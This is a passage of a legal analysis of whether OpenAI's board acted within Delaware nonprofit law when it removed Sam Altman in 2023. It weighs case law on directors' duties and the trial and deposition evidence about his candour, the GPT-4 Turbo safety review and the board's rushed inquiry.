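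The judges reviewed a share exchange much more strictly. In 1985 the foundation swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held Alleghany stock, so they had to prove that the exchange was entirely fair. They met that burden, partly because the foundation got the market price and would have received less from the alternatives. A dismissal has no market price to compare against, so OpenAI's directors would have had more trouble meeting this test if they had faced it.

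Not For Private Gain used the "palpable and identifiable threat" test to oppose OpenAI's later plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business. That argument concerned giving up the nonprofit's main means of pursuing its purpose. Replacing the person who runs the business is a much smaller step, and a challenger would have to show why it was comparably dangerous.

The closest precedent is probably *Bishop Macram Max Gassis, et al. v. Neil Corkery, et al.* (2014), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Oberly* to the removal of a charity's public face. Gassis was a Catholic bishop from Sudan, and the charity, which bore his name, had raised more than $25 million over 15 years for people in the war-torn Nuba Mountains. By 2010 several directors thought he spent donors' money extravagantly on travel, suspected that other charities had already paid for some of his projects, and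 believed he regarded the fund as his own property. They also found him very difficult to work with.

Those directors prepared for his departure without telling him. They surveyed donors about whether they would keep giving if he left, and tested fundraising letters without his signature. In August 2013, six of the eight directors voted to remove him from the board, effective on his seventy-fifth birthday.

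Gassis argued that his name was so valuable to the charity that the directors necessarily breached their duty by risking its loss. The judge, Sam Glasscock, disagreed, writing that weighing that loss against the harm of keeping Gassis was "precisely the type of business decision the board is charged with making". He described the directors' conduct as "far from transparent", but found that they had acted for the people of Sudan and had not threatened the charity's purpose. Gassis also lost his appeal, according to Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Gassis v. Corkery, No. 451, 2014 (Del.)* (2015), a note by the law firm that defended the ruling.

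Altman's supporters also argued that the organisation could not do without him. Foley & Lardner credit him with a key role in raising $13 billion and securing computing power from Microsoft. On Glasscock's reasoning, weighing his value was up to the board, which could still choose to remove him.

A judge could distinguish *Gassis* from Altman's removal on two grounds. Gassis's position on the board was largely honorary, whereas Altman ran OpenAI. The charity's directors had also surveyed donors in the autumn of 2012, well before the vote, while Foley & Lardner fault OpenAI's board for its "utter unpreparedness" for the backlash. Even so, *Gassis* makes it very difficult to argue that removing an admired and commercially valuable leader is improper in itself.

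### To whom the directors owed their duties

In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders as a group. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of a charitable foundation had to manage it for its beneficiaries, whom the attorney general represents. Fred Kirby's behaviour toward his siblings, who were fellow directors, might show "a lack of brotherly regard", but he owed them no fiduciary duty as directors. In *Gassis v. Corkery*, Gassis argued unsuccessfully that he had a claim as a member as well as a director.

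The four directors therefore owed Altman no fiduciary duty as chief executive or as a colleague on the board. He had whatever rights his contract and the bylaws gave him. *Demoulas* further weakens the case for warning him. The judge said that directors do not owe duties even to an individual shareholder who controls the company. He also thought that *VGS* and *Adlerstein*, the decisions that best support a duty to warn, were wrong.

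OpenAI's employees had the protection of their contracts and employment law, but they too could not require the directors to put their interests first, even though the dismissal endangered a share sale that would have made many of them rich.

It is harder to say whether the directors owed duties to investors, because the investors had put their money into the companies beneath the nonprofit. Since a 1991 case about the restaurant business USACafes, Delaware courts have held that people who control a business through its managing entity can owe duties to that business and its investors. OpenAI's directors controlled the capped-profit company in this way. But Delaware lets the parties to such a company change or remove those duties by agreement, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company's operating agreement changed them to put the charitable mission first. That left investors mainly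 with their contractual rights.

Foley & Lardner doubts that the law allowed the board to prioritise humanity "to the exclusion of" investors and employees. The firm cites a line from *Oberly* about measuring nonprofit directors' duties by corporate standards. In that line, the court was reporting what Fred's siblings had conceded. The court itself adopted corporate standards later in the opinion, but it applied them to decisions that directors make for a charity's beneficiaries and did not substitute investors for those beneficiaries.

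The firm's concern is stronger if it is about the charity's own interests. Directors must protect a charity's assets, and the nonprofit's most valuable asset by far was its stake in the business. If investors withdrew or staff left, the charity could lose much of that value and its influence over how people build AI, so the directors had to consider how both groups would react.

### Whether obedience is a separate duty

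In discussing Altman's dismissal, Mark Franco (2026), a partner at the law firm Rimon, lists obedience as a duty alongside care and loyalty, as Schizer did at the trial. Foley & Lardner name only care and loyalty as the primary duties. In their view, a director who knowingly abandons the corporation's purpose breaches the duty of loyalty because he is no longer acting for the corporation in good faith.

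The two views lead to different results when directors make an honest mistake. Suppose the lifeboat charity's directors sincerely believe that running a sailing school counts as sea rescue, and spend the lifeboat money on one. If obedience is a separate duty, they have breached it whatever they believed. If it is part of loyalty, their sincerity is a good defence, and a challenger would have to show that they were grossly negligent in reaching that belief.

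*Oberly* closes most of this gap without using the word "obedience." Under that case, directors exceed their powers when their decision palpably threatens the nonprofit's purpose, even if they meant well. Whether the duty is labeled obedience therefore matters mainly to whether the directors are personally at fault, and much less to whether their decision stands.

The disagreement between the two versions of the duty makes no difference to Altman's removal. Choosing who runs the organisation is an ordinary part of pursuing its purpose, and the directors could do it without misreading the certificate. If the removal served the purpose, or was at least a rational attempt to serve it, the directors satisfied both versions of the duty. If it clearly threatened the purpose, it was beyond their powers under either version. A claim that the four directors secretly had another aim would be an allegation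 of bad faith, which both sides treat as disloyalty.

### Removals a board may, must and may not make

People arguing about OpenAI often confuse three claims that need very different evidence: that the board was allowed to remove Altman, that it was required to, and that it was forbidden to.

Most dismissals fall into the first group. If the lifeboat charity's manager is competent and popular but has twice given the directors repair figures that turned out to be wrong, they might stop trusting him and dismiss him. Another board might have warned him and kept him. A court would not choose between the two decisions, since both are rational ways to run the charity.

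A duty to dismiss is much rarer. Suppose the directors learn that the manager is sending crews out in a boat he knows has failed its safety inspection. They order him to stop, but he continues. If they have no other way of stopping him, leaving him in charge would be a conscious disregard of their responsibilities, which is a form of bad faith. Their duty is to protect the crews and the charity, and they are required to dismiss him only if nothing less will do that.

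The board of a lifeboat charity may not dismiss its manager for refusing to lend the boat to a director's sightseeing business. Even if the bylaws let the directors remove a manager without giving a reason, they would be using that power for private gain. A dismissal with an innocent motive can also be forbidden if it threatens the charity's purpose badly enough. For example, if only the manager can launch the boat, dismissing him just before a storm without a replacement may leave the town without a rescue service.

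To defend Altman's removal, the 2023 board needed to show only that the law permitted it. Critics often ask for proof of serious misconduct, which would matter if the directors had to show that they were obliged to act, but Delaware law does not require that. Their argument that the dismissal nearly destroyed OpenAI is more relevant, because it implies that the law forbade the removal. To succeed, they would have to show a palpable threat to the charitable purpose, and a threat to the company's valuation would not be enough by itself.

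Some of the board's defenders also claim more than they need to when they say the mission required Altman's removal. If it did, the directors who agreed to his return four days later would have to explain what had changed. The defenders need only argue that the directors were free to remove him, in which case the directors were also free to reconsider, as long as they did so for the charity's sake.

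## Whether lack of candour was a sufficient ground

Lack of candour was a sufficient ground for dismissing Altman. The board needed no cause, so the directors did not have to prove that he had lied to them. Directors who sincerely distrust what their chief executive tells them have a rational reason to replace him.

It is harder to say whether Altman misled the board. Sworn, first-hand testimony supports some of the allegations, but others rest on unsworn accounts or on what one colleague told another.

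### What a chief executive has to tell the board

In Delaware, officers owe a corporation the same duties of care and loyalty as directors do, including a duty to give the board the information it needs. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue a chief executive who had negotiated a merger without telling his board that an investor on the other side had discussed a much larger pay package with him. The test was whether the information would have been important to the directors in doing their job.

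A chief executive must therefore report what bears on the board's decisions and oversight, but not every product update. Anything he does report must be true. Silence is usually easier to excuse than a false statement. If the manager of the lifeboat charity fits a new engine and doesn't mention it, he may have thought it routine. But if he falsely says the inspector has passed the engine, the directors will stop asking questions they ought to ask.

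To win damages from Altman, OpenAI would have had to prove that he broke these duties. The directors could dismiss him without such proof, and could rely on screenshots and hearsay. A court would judge them on what they knew when they voted in November 2023, although testimony from 2025 and 2026 can show whether they were right.

The board's announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour in his communications "with the board", but much of the evidence concerns what he told other executives. If he lied to them, the board had good reason to distrust him, but that would not by itself prove the charge it published.

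### Sutskever's memo

The fullest written case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said they asked him for supporting material after he had described his concerns to them. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, and remembered him asking something like whether Sutskever had screenshots.

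Sutskever's memo opens by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever testified that he believed this at the time and thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

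Most of the memo describes particular episodes, illustrated with screenshots. It accuses Altman of lying to Murati about a lawyer's opinion, and of "subtle retaliation" after she gave him critical feedback. It also covers his dealings with Sutskever and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki. The memo says that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap.

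Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he checked almost none of her information with the other people involved, which limits the memo's weight as evidence. Murati later gave a first-hand account of the same episodes under oath, but her testimony and the memo should be treated largely as one source.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 on a dossier of about 70 pages. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the magazine's material as memos by several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. The 70 pages are probably compatible with the 52-page court exhibit, which covers only Altman. The larger figure may include the Brockman memo or other documents Sutskever collected, but this is a guess because the Brockman memo's length is unknown.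 Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so his notes cannot be evidence of events in 2023.

Accounts also differ on how long Sutskever worked on the case. Republic World's *OpenAI showdown* says he spent about a year gathering evidence, while *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) carries a CNN report that he spent months. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. The longer figure may combine the time he spent considering removal with the time he spent collecting screenshots.

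### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being informed about things," as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*.

Shivon Zilis, also on the board at the time, supported Toner's account. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, a Reuters report, quotes Zilis as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence calls for some caution. But Toner has no such connection, and both women testified under oath about what they themselves had known.

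Taylor and Summers replied for OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reason to consider the launch less important, but it does not rebut the claim that the directors heard nothing about it beforehand.

The answer is partly convincing. Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and a chief executive could have believed in good faith that a chat interface for an existing model did not need the board's attention. The directors also kept Altman on for almost a year afterwards, so if this was a reason to dismiss him, it was not an urgent one.

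It matters mainly for what came later. If the board complained as strongly as Zilis says, Altman knew from then on that his directors wanted to be told about releases, and he would have had much less excuse for keeping quiet again.

### The startup fund and Altman's other interests

OpenAI runs a startup fund that invests in young AI companies. The fund carried OpenAI's name, but Altman controlled it as general partner. The Verge (2026) lists his stake in the fund among the subjects on which he allegedly lied to the board or left something out. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman never told the directors he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She was not under oath, but as a director she knew what he had told her.

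In response, Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund and held the position temporarily (Lopatto, 2026). He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to any of the others would have had adverse tax effects.

If that is right, Altman had an innocent reason for controlling the fund and did not profit from it. But Toner's complaint was that the board did not know. Control of an investment fund matters even when it is unpaid, because the general partner has power over where the money goes. Directors assessing which of their colleagues were financially independent would have wanted to know about it.

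Altman's handling of his interest in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is some evidence of candour. He and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board, and neither voted on a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from it. Zilis testified that the deal was "super out of left field" and gave her a bad feeling. Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put Altman's share at about a third of the company, worth roughly $1.6 billion.

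Altman's Helion stake therefore raises a question about conflicts of interest, but his disclosure of it helps him on candour. The disclosure fits his general testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice, that he disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. Because he told the board about a stake that large, he is less likely to have deliberately hidden an unpaid position in a fund, although he could have done so. Carelessness seems at least as plausible as deliberate concealment.

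Molo also attacked Altman for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning his indirect interest through Y Combinator. The testimony may affect how much a jury believes him, but it has little to do with what he told the directors.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. In autumn 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of its main model, and had to decide whether the model needed this review.

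Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided it did not, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and concluded that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

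The allegation that Altman misreported Kwon's legal advice to Murati is the most precise in the case, because it concerns a specific statement between two named people, which Murati then checked. She knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what Kwon had told Altman. Lawyers often qualify their advice, and someone in a hurry can hear "probably" as "yes". A sworn account from Kwon of his conversation with Altman would be better evidence on that point than anything Murati could add.

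The allegation also needs a link to the board of directors, which Toner supplied. She testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman told the directors no review was needed. If he knew then that the lawyers disagreed, he misled the directors about a safety procedure days before they dismissed him.

Other evidence conflicts with part of her account. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* says Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had. Perhaps the review came late, or Toner never learned of it. Whether the review took place does not settle whether Altman told the truth about it.

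That distinction matters for the evidence of David Schizer, the nonprofit expert Musk's lawyers hired. He told the jury that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required, even if the model turns out to be safe. He said that AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, and that it was also unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reports that he was assuming facts that Molo still had to prove. If the safety board did review GPT-4 Turbo, one of those assumptions was wrong.

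The rest of Schizer's opinion still holds. A false statement about legal clearance would be serious with or without a review, because directors who hear that the lawyers are satisfied will usually ask no further questions. But a board that "cannot accept" such a statement does not have to dismiss the chief executive who made it. OpenAI's board could have reprimanded Altman, or required Kwon to report to it directly before each release.

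Toner had an earlier reason to worry about the procedure. After GPT-4's release, she learned that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval. Microsoft's release counts against Altman only if he knew about it and failed to tell the directors. More broadly, Toner testified that he had not given the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

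Murati did not think her complaint was about safety. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports that she said her issue was "about Sam creating chaos".

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-authored a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI, including that users could easily get round its products' safeguards. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI.

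Altman then discussed with other directors whether she should leave the board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he and Altman had discussed it, though he did not remember the specifics, and that he had expressed support for her leaving at least once. He had found the paper a strange thing for a director to write, and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

Altman was entitled to seek votes in those conversations, but he allegedly did so dishonestly. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that when directors compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them to their colleagues as supporting Toner's removal. Toner said in her 2024 podcast that he had lied to other directors to push her out. TheZvi repeats the accusation as fact in *OpenAI*, a commentary on Sutskever's deposition, but adds no evidence for it.

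These accounts are unsworn. The best witnesses would be a director who heard Altman attribute a view to a colleague, and that colleague. Both were on the 2023 board, so the directors could test the claim by talking to one another and were much better placed to judge it than anybody is now.

In March 2024 Altman said that he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and that he should have dealt with it "with more grace and care", but he did not admit to misquoting anyone.

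If true, this accusation is probably the most serious, because it means Altman made a false statement about a board decision directly to the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Unlike the Bäckers' deception at QLess, Altman's alleged deception failed, so there was no decision for a court to undo, but the directors could still treat it as a reason to remove him.

### Setting executives against one another

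Murati testified under oath that Altman undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another. She said she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. Much of this testimony was first-hand.

Sutskever also had some direct knowledge. He said in his deposition that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. His other examples were weaker. He had heard only from Murati that Altman set her against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. He also blamed Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, demands Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected outright. This last complaint was about indecision, and concerned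 events at least three years old by November 2023.

McCauley testified that Altman's behaviour led to "repeated crisis events" at the organisation, and said the board was hearing that other people had begun to copy his dishonesty. She called this a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Since she was partly relaying what staff had told the directors, her evidence is better on what the board believed than on what Altman did. Altman denied that he had fostered such a culture.

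Some of this is ordinary bad management. Chief executives do tell people what they want to hear, and rival executives do feel undermined. It becomes a matter for the board when directors ask two executives the same question and get different but sincere answers because Altman told them different things. Part-time outside directors have few ways to find out what is going on besides asking executives.

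Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Once he had gone, she thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The decision belonged to the board, and she could reasonably think both that he had lied to her and that OpenAI needed him. But although she was the board's most important source, she did not conclude from her own evidence that he should be removed.

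### Altman's answer

*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and that their decision had "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

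Altman replied in equally general terms. When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had accused him under oath of lying, misleading or deceiving them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that he answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people in business. He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying. He said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board". Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that his lawyers afterwards filed a brief calling the questions "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

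Altman's denial of intent matters much less to whether the board could dismiss him than it would if OpenAI had sued him. A breakdown of trust between a board and its chief executive is a good reason for dismissal, whoever caused it. Altman's own description of November 2023 comes close to conceding such a breakdown, and WilmerHale, whose review backed him, also attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust.

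None of the main witnesses was disinterested. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies. But Sutskever also told the jury that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong financial reason to protect its chief executive's reputation, and he still confirmed what he had written in the memo. Altman was a defendant, and Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job.

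### Which allegations could justify dismissal

A more useful test than legality alone is whether one allegation, if believed, would have given a careful director of this charity good reason to stop trusting Altman.

| Allegation | Enough alone, if true? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT | No | Strong: two directors testified to it, and OpenAI disputes only its importance |
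| He did not tell the board that he controlled the startup fund | Probably not, if he gained nothing | Mixed: he admits the position, but the claim of non-disclosure rests mainly on Toner's unsworn account |
| He falsely claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo | Yes, if he knew it was false | Fairly strong on what he told Murati; weaker on what he knew and whether a review took place |
| He misquoted directors to get Toner removed | Yes | Contested: the public accounts are unsworn, and he admits only to poor handling |
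| He set executives against one another | Yes as bad management; no as lack of candour with the board | Fairly strong on conflicting statements; contested on his motives |

The allegations about ChatGPT and the startup fund matter mainly in combination with the others. One missed disclosure can be an oversight, but innocent explanations become harder to believe after several missed disclosures and complaints from the directors, because every explanation would have to be true.

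That reasoning works only if the allegations come from different sources. The allegations about GPT-4 Turbo and the quarrels among executives depend heavily on Murati, whose material filled Sutskever's memo, so a mistake of hers could have affected several of them. But the directors knew firsthand how they had learned of ChatGPT, what they had known about the startup fund, and whether Altman had described their views on Toner correctly. Their own experience supported the same conclusion as her screenshots. This is the best reason for thinking their distrust was reasonable, even if some details in the memo were wrong.

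The evidence does not show that the directors had to dismiss Altman. Even in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, they could have demanded written legal advice and had Kwon and the safety board report to them directly. They would have had a duty to remove him only if such measures could not have protected the charity. McCauley's testimony about his resistance to oversight does not prove that.

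## Whether the directors inquired enough and were free of conflicts

The directors did little to investigate Altman and prepared badly for the aftermath of his dismissal. A Delaware court would probably still not have called either failure gross negligence. Critics' allegations that the directors had conflicts of interest look even weaker than a claim of gross negligence.

### Several weeks of private talks

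Toner described the board's preparation most fully in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said the board had been trying to create better structures and processes for dealing with Altman. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives told the directors about experiences with him that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said they could not trust him, spoke of "psychological abuse", and saw no point in giving him more feedback because they did not think he would change. They also sent screenshots. Toner said the directors discussed all of this for several weeks.

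Toner did not name the executives, but they were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that the process started when Sutskever asked for a conversation and raised serious concerns. Field reports her saying that what he and Murati told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Perhaps six weeks passed between those talks and the directors' signatures of 16 November. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for much longer, but the independent directors seem to have had his material only that autumn.

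The directors checked more than their critics usually acknowledge. They asked Sutskever for screenshots to back up his complaints, and Toner had earlier checked one of Altman's claims herself. TheZvi's *OpenAI #12* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which Altman claimed that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 and Toner found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, places the conversation in winter 2022. Hagey also reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley had not said this, and the directors could establish that by asking her.

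The three independent directors also heard from Murati directly, and Toner testified that these conversations were "a significant factor" in the decision. So the directors did not rely on Sutskever's account alone, even if most of the documents came through him.

Outside this circle they told almost nobody except, in Toner's words, "our legal team". They expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he learned of the plan, and Sutskever feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear". According to Brockman's public account at the time, Murati learned of the decision the night before the announcement, and the rest of the management team learned only after Altman did. Foley & Lardner cite reports that Microsoft heard minutes before the public did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have called him beforehand and that he considered it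 "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

### The people Sutskever did not ask

The most damaging evidence about the inquiry comes from Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him in his deposition whether the process had been correct, he answered that it "was rushed", and that he thought this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

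Eddy then went through Sutskever's memo and asked whom he had consulted. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misreported. He had not asked Brad Lightcap about the story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, although it supposedly came from Lightcap. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati that the memo describes.

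Some omissions are harder to excuse because Sutskever had named people the directors could ask. In the memo he suggested that they might talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and as far as he knew nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. By the time of the deposition he had come to think that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation".

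Sutskever had reasons to distance himself from the removal. He had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But on these points he was mostly admitting to his own omissions, which makes him easier to believe. His evidence is weaker on what the other directors did. He recalled no discussion with them about approaching the people in the memo, but D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner could have telephoned McGrew without telling him. I doubt they did, given how closely they guarded the secret.

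The directors also needed to consider what Murati, their main informant, stood to gain, since she was about to become interim chief executive. There is little sign that she wanted the job, and within days she was working to bring Altman back. Her complaints also went back more than a year. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she objected to the "chaos and churn" caused by his constant changes of priority. A director who saw it would have had good reason to think she had not recently invented her grievances. In it, however, she criticised his management and did not accuse him of lying. Murati later testified that her concerns were "completely management related", while Toner said on the podcast that the two executives had since tried to play down what they told the board.

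The public knows even less about the inquiry into Brockman. Only lawyers are known to have copies of Sutskever's memo about him. The memo on Altman repeats an unflattering story about Brockman's previous job, which Sutskever had heard from Murati and did not check with Brockman. If Sutskever also relied on unchecked accounts throughout the Brockman memo, the case for removing Brockman as a director may have rested on less evidence than the case against Altman.

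### Gross negligence and the sale of Trans Union

Delaware judges describe gross negligence as reckless indifference or conduct outside the bounds of reason. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the obvious comparison, since the directors in that case lost solely because they lacked information.

Trans Union's directors came to their meeting without knowing that it was about selling the company. They had no valuation and did not ask how Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had chosen the price he himself suggested to the buyer. OpenAI's directors had weeks to think, had a long memo to read, and could question the main witness. They also knew some of the facts from their own dealings with Altman. On those facts alone, they look much more careful than Trans Union's directors.

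Sutskever's remark about inexperience is weaker evidence against OpenAI's directors than it seems. Four of Trans Union's five outside directors were chief executives of other companies and the fifth had been dean of a business school, and the court still held them grossly negligent. Their experience did not excuse their failure to ask questions. OpenAI's directors asked some, so inexperience alone should not make them liable. Foley & Lardner are probably right that no one on OpenAI's board had deep experience of governing a company or even a nonprofit. This helps explain the board's mistakes, but it is not in itself a breach of duty.

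The better argument against OpenAI's board is that the directors did not ask Kwon about the legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. A short conversation with him might have settled whether Altman had invented it, much as a valuation would have shown Trans Union's directors whether the price was fair. However, Altman's dismissal did not depend on the GPT-4 Turbo allegation the way the sale of Trans Union depended on its price. The directors could have learned that Kwon's advice was ambiguous, dropped that allegation, and still distrusted Altman because of what he had said about McCauley.

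The directors could also have invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on information from its officers and employees. They may rely on outsiders too, if the outsiders were chosen with reasonable care and the subject is within their expertise. Murati and Sutskever were senior employees reporting on events at their own workplace, which is close to the ordinary case the statute covers.

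In *Van Gorkom* the court refused to apply that protection. It said that a report must be relevant to the decision and must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's presentation failed this test because he had not read the merger agreement he was describing. Sutskever is open to a similar criticism, since he passed on accounts of conversations at which he had not been present. Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley are in a stronger position because they had spoken to Murati themselves. But they also had the names of other people to ask, so they could hardly say they thought the inquiry was complete.

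I think the investigation passes Delaware's test without much difficulty. It would be a closer case under California's stricter standard, where the failure to ask Kwon would be the strongest ground for a challenge.

### Whether Altman should have had a hearing

Under Delaware law, a chief executive who serves at the board's pleasure has no right to a hearing. The US Constitution gives some government employees that right, but OpenAI is a private body. An employment contract could have promised Altman a chance to respond, but if OpenAI had broken that promise, he could probably have sued only for money.

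The directors still owed the charity a duty of care, so it matters whether they needed Altman's answers to decide sensibly. He later gave a tax reason for his control of the startup fund and described the rest as "misunderstandings". If the directors had heard this in November 2023, they might have thought the fund less important.

Toner's reply is that the directors had already heard plenty of such explanations. She said on the podcast that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding account of any single episode, but the accumulation over years persuaded all four directors that they could not believe him. This is a reasonable answer as far as Altman himself is concerned, since a board learns little from the denial of a man whose word it no longer trusts.

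Distrust of Altman is a weaker excuse for not questioning other people. The directors could have compared his explanation with what Kwon or Yoon remembered, as investigators usually do with a witness they distrust. Their only justification for not doing so was the fear of a leak. That fear was rational, because they could not be sure of Sutskever's vote, but part of the danger disappeared once all four had signed. They could have spent Thursday evening or Friday morning calling witnesses, and delayed the announcement if the answers surprised them.

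### No plan for the day after

Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves about the likely effects of a decision as well as the reasons for it. Directors deciding whether to replace Altman therefore needed at least a rough idea of how the staff and Microsoft would react, although Delaware has no rule that a board must prepare a communications plan before it dismisses someone.

Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal, but they did. They were expecting to sell shares soon in a sale that Altman had helped to arrange, so someone on the board should have foreseen that they would mind.

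The directors' handling of Murati was worse because the whole plan depended on her. According to TheZvi's summary of Hagey, they counted on her support but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to replace him. They were trying to conceal how much of their information had come from her, which might explain their silence with the staff but hardly their silence with Murati herself. Toner testified that Murati told the directors she would not serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. In Toner's view, Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind" and could legitimize the decision herself.

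The directors eventually explained their decision to Murati. Early on Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but by then they were replacing her with Shear. Robertson and colleagues report that she thought the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She knew most about where the evidence came from, but her complaint was about what the directors did with it.

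Without a clear explanation from the board, others supplied their own. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice). Nadella said that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and he suspected "jealousies".

Governance specialists criticised the board on these grounds within days. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, said in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) that a Friday afternoon announcement denied employees the conversations that might have reassured them. She said the board may have been right to remove Altman, but thought it had undermined its own goals by handling the removal badly. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre in San Francisco, was astonished that Brockman, the chairman,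 had not known. Epstein's criticism seems unfair, because Brockman was losing his own seat and telling him would have been much the same as telling Altman.

I would expect a challenger trying to prove gross negligence to focus on the directors' inquiry. The information at issue was important, and some of it was obvious. But the directors had chosen a successor who knew the company well, and their need for secrecy limited whom they could consult. Judges also try not to infer carelessness from a bad result. A court would probably have found ordinary negligence, which falls short of the gross negligence Delaware requires.

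### The argument over legal advice

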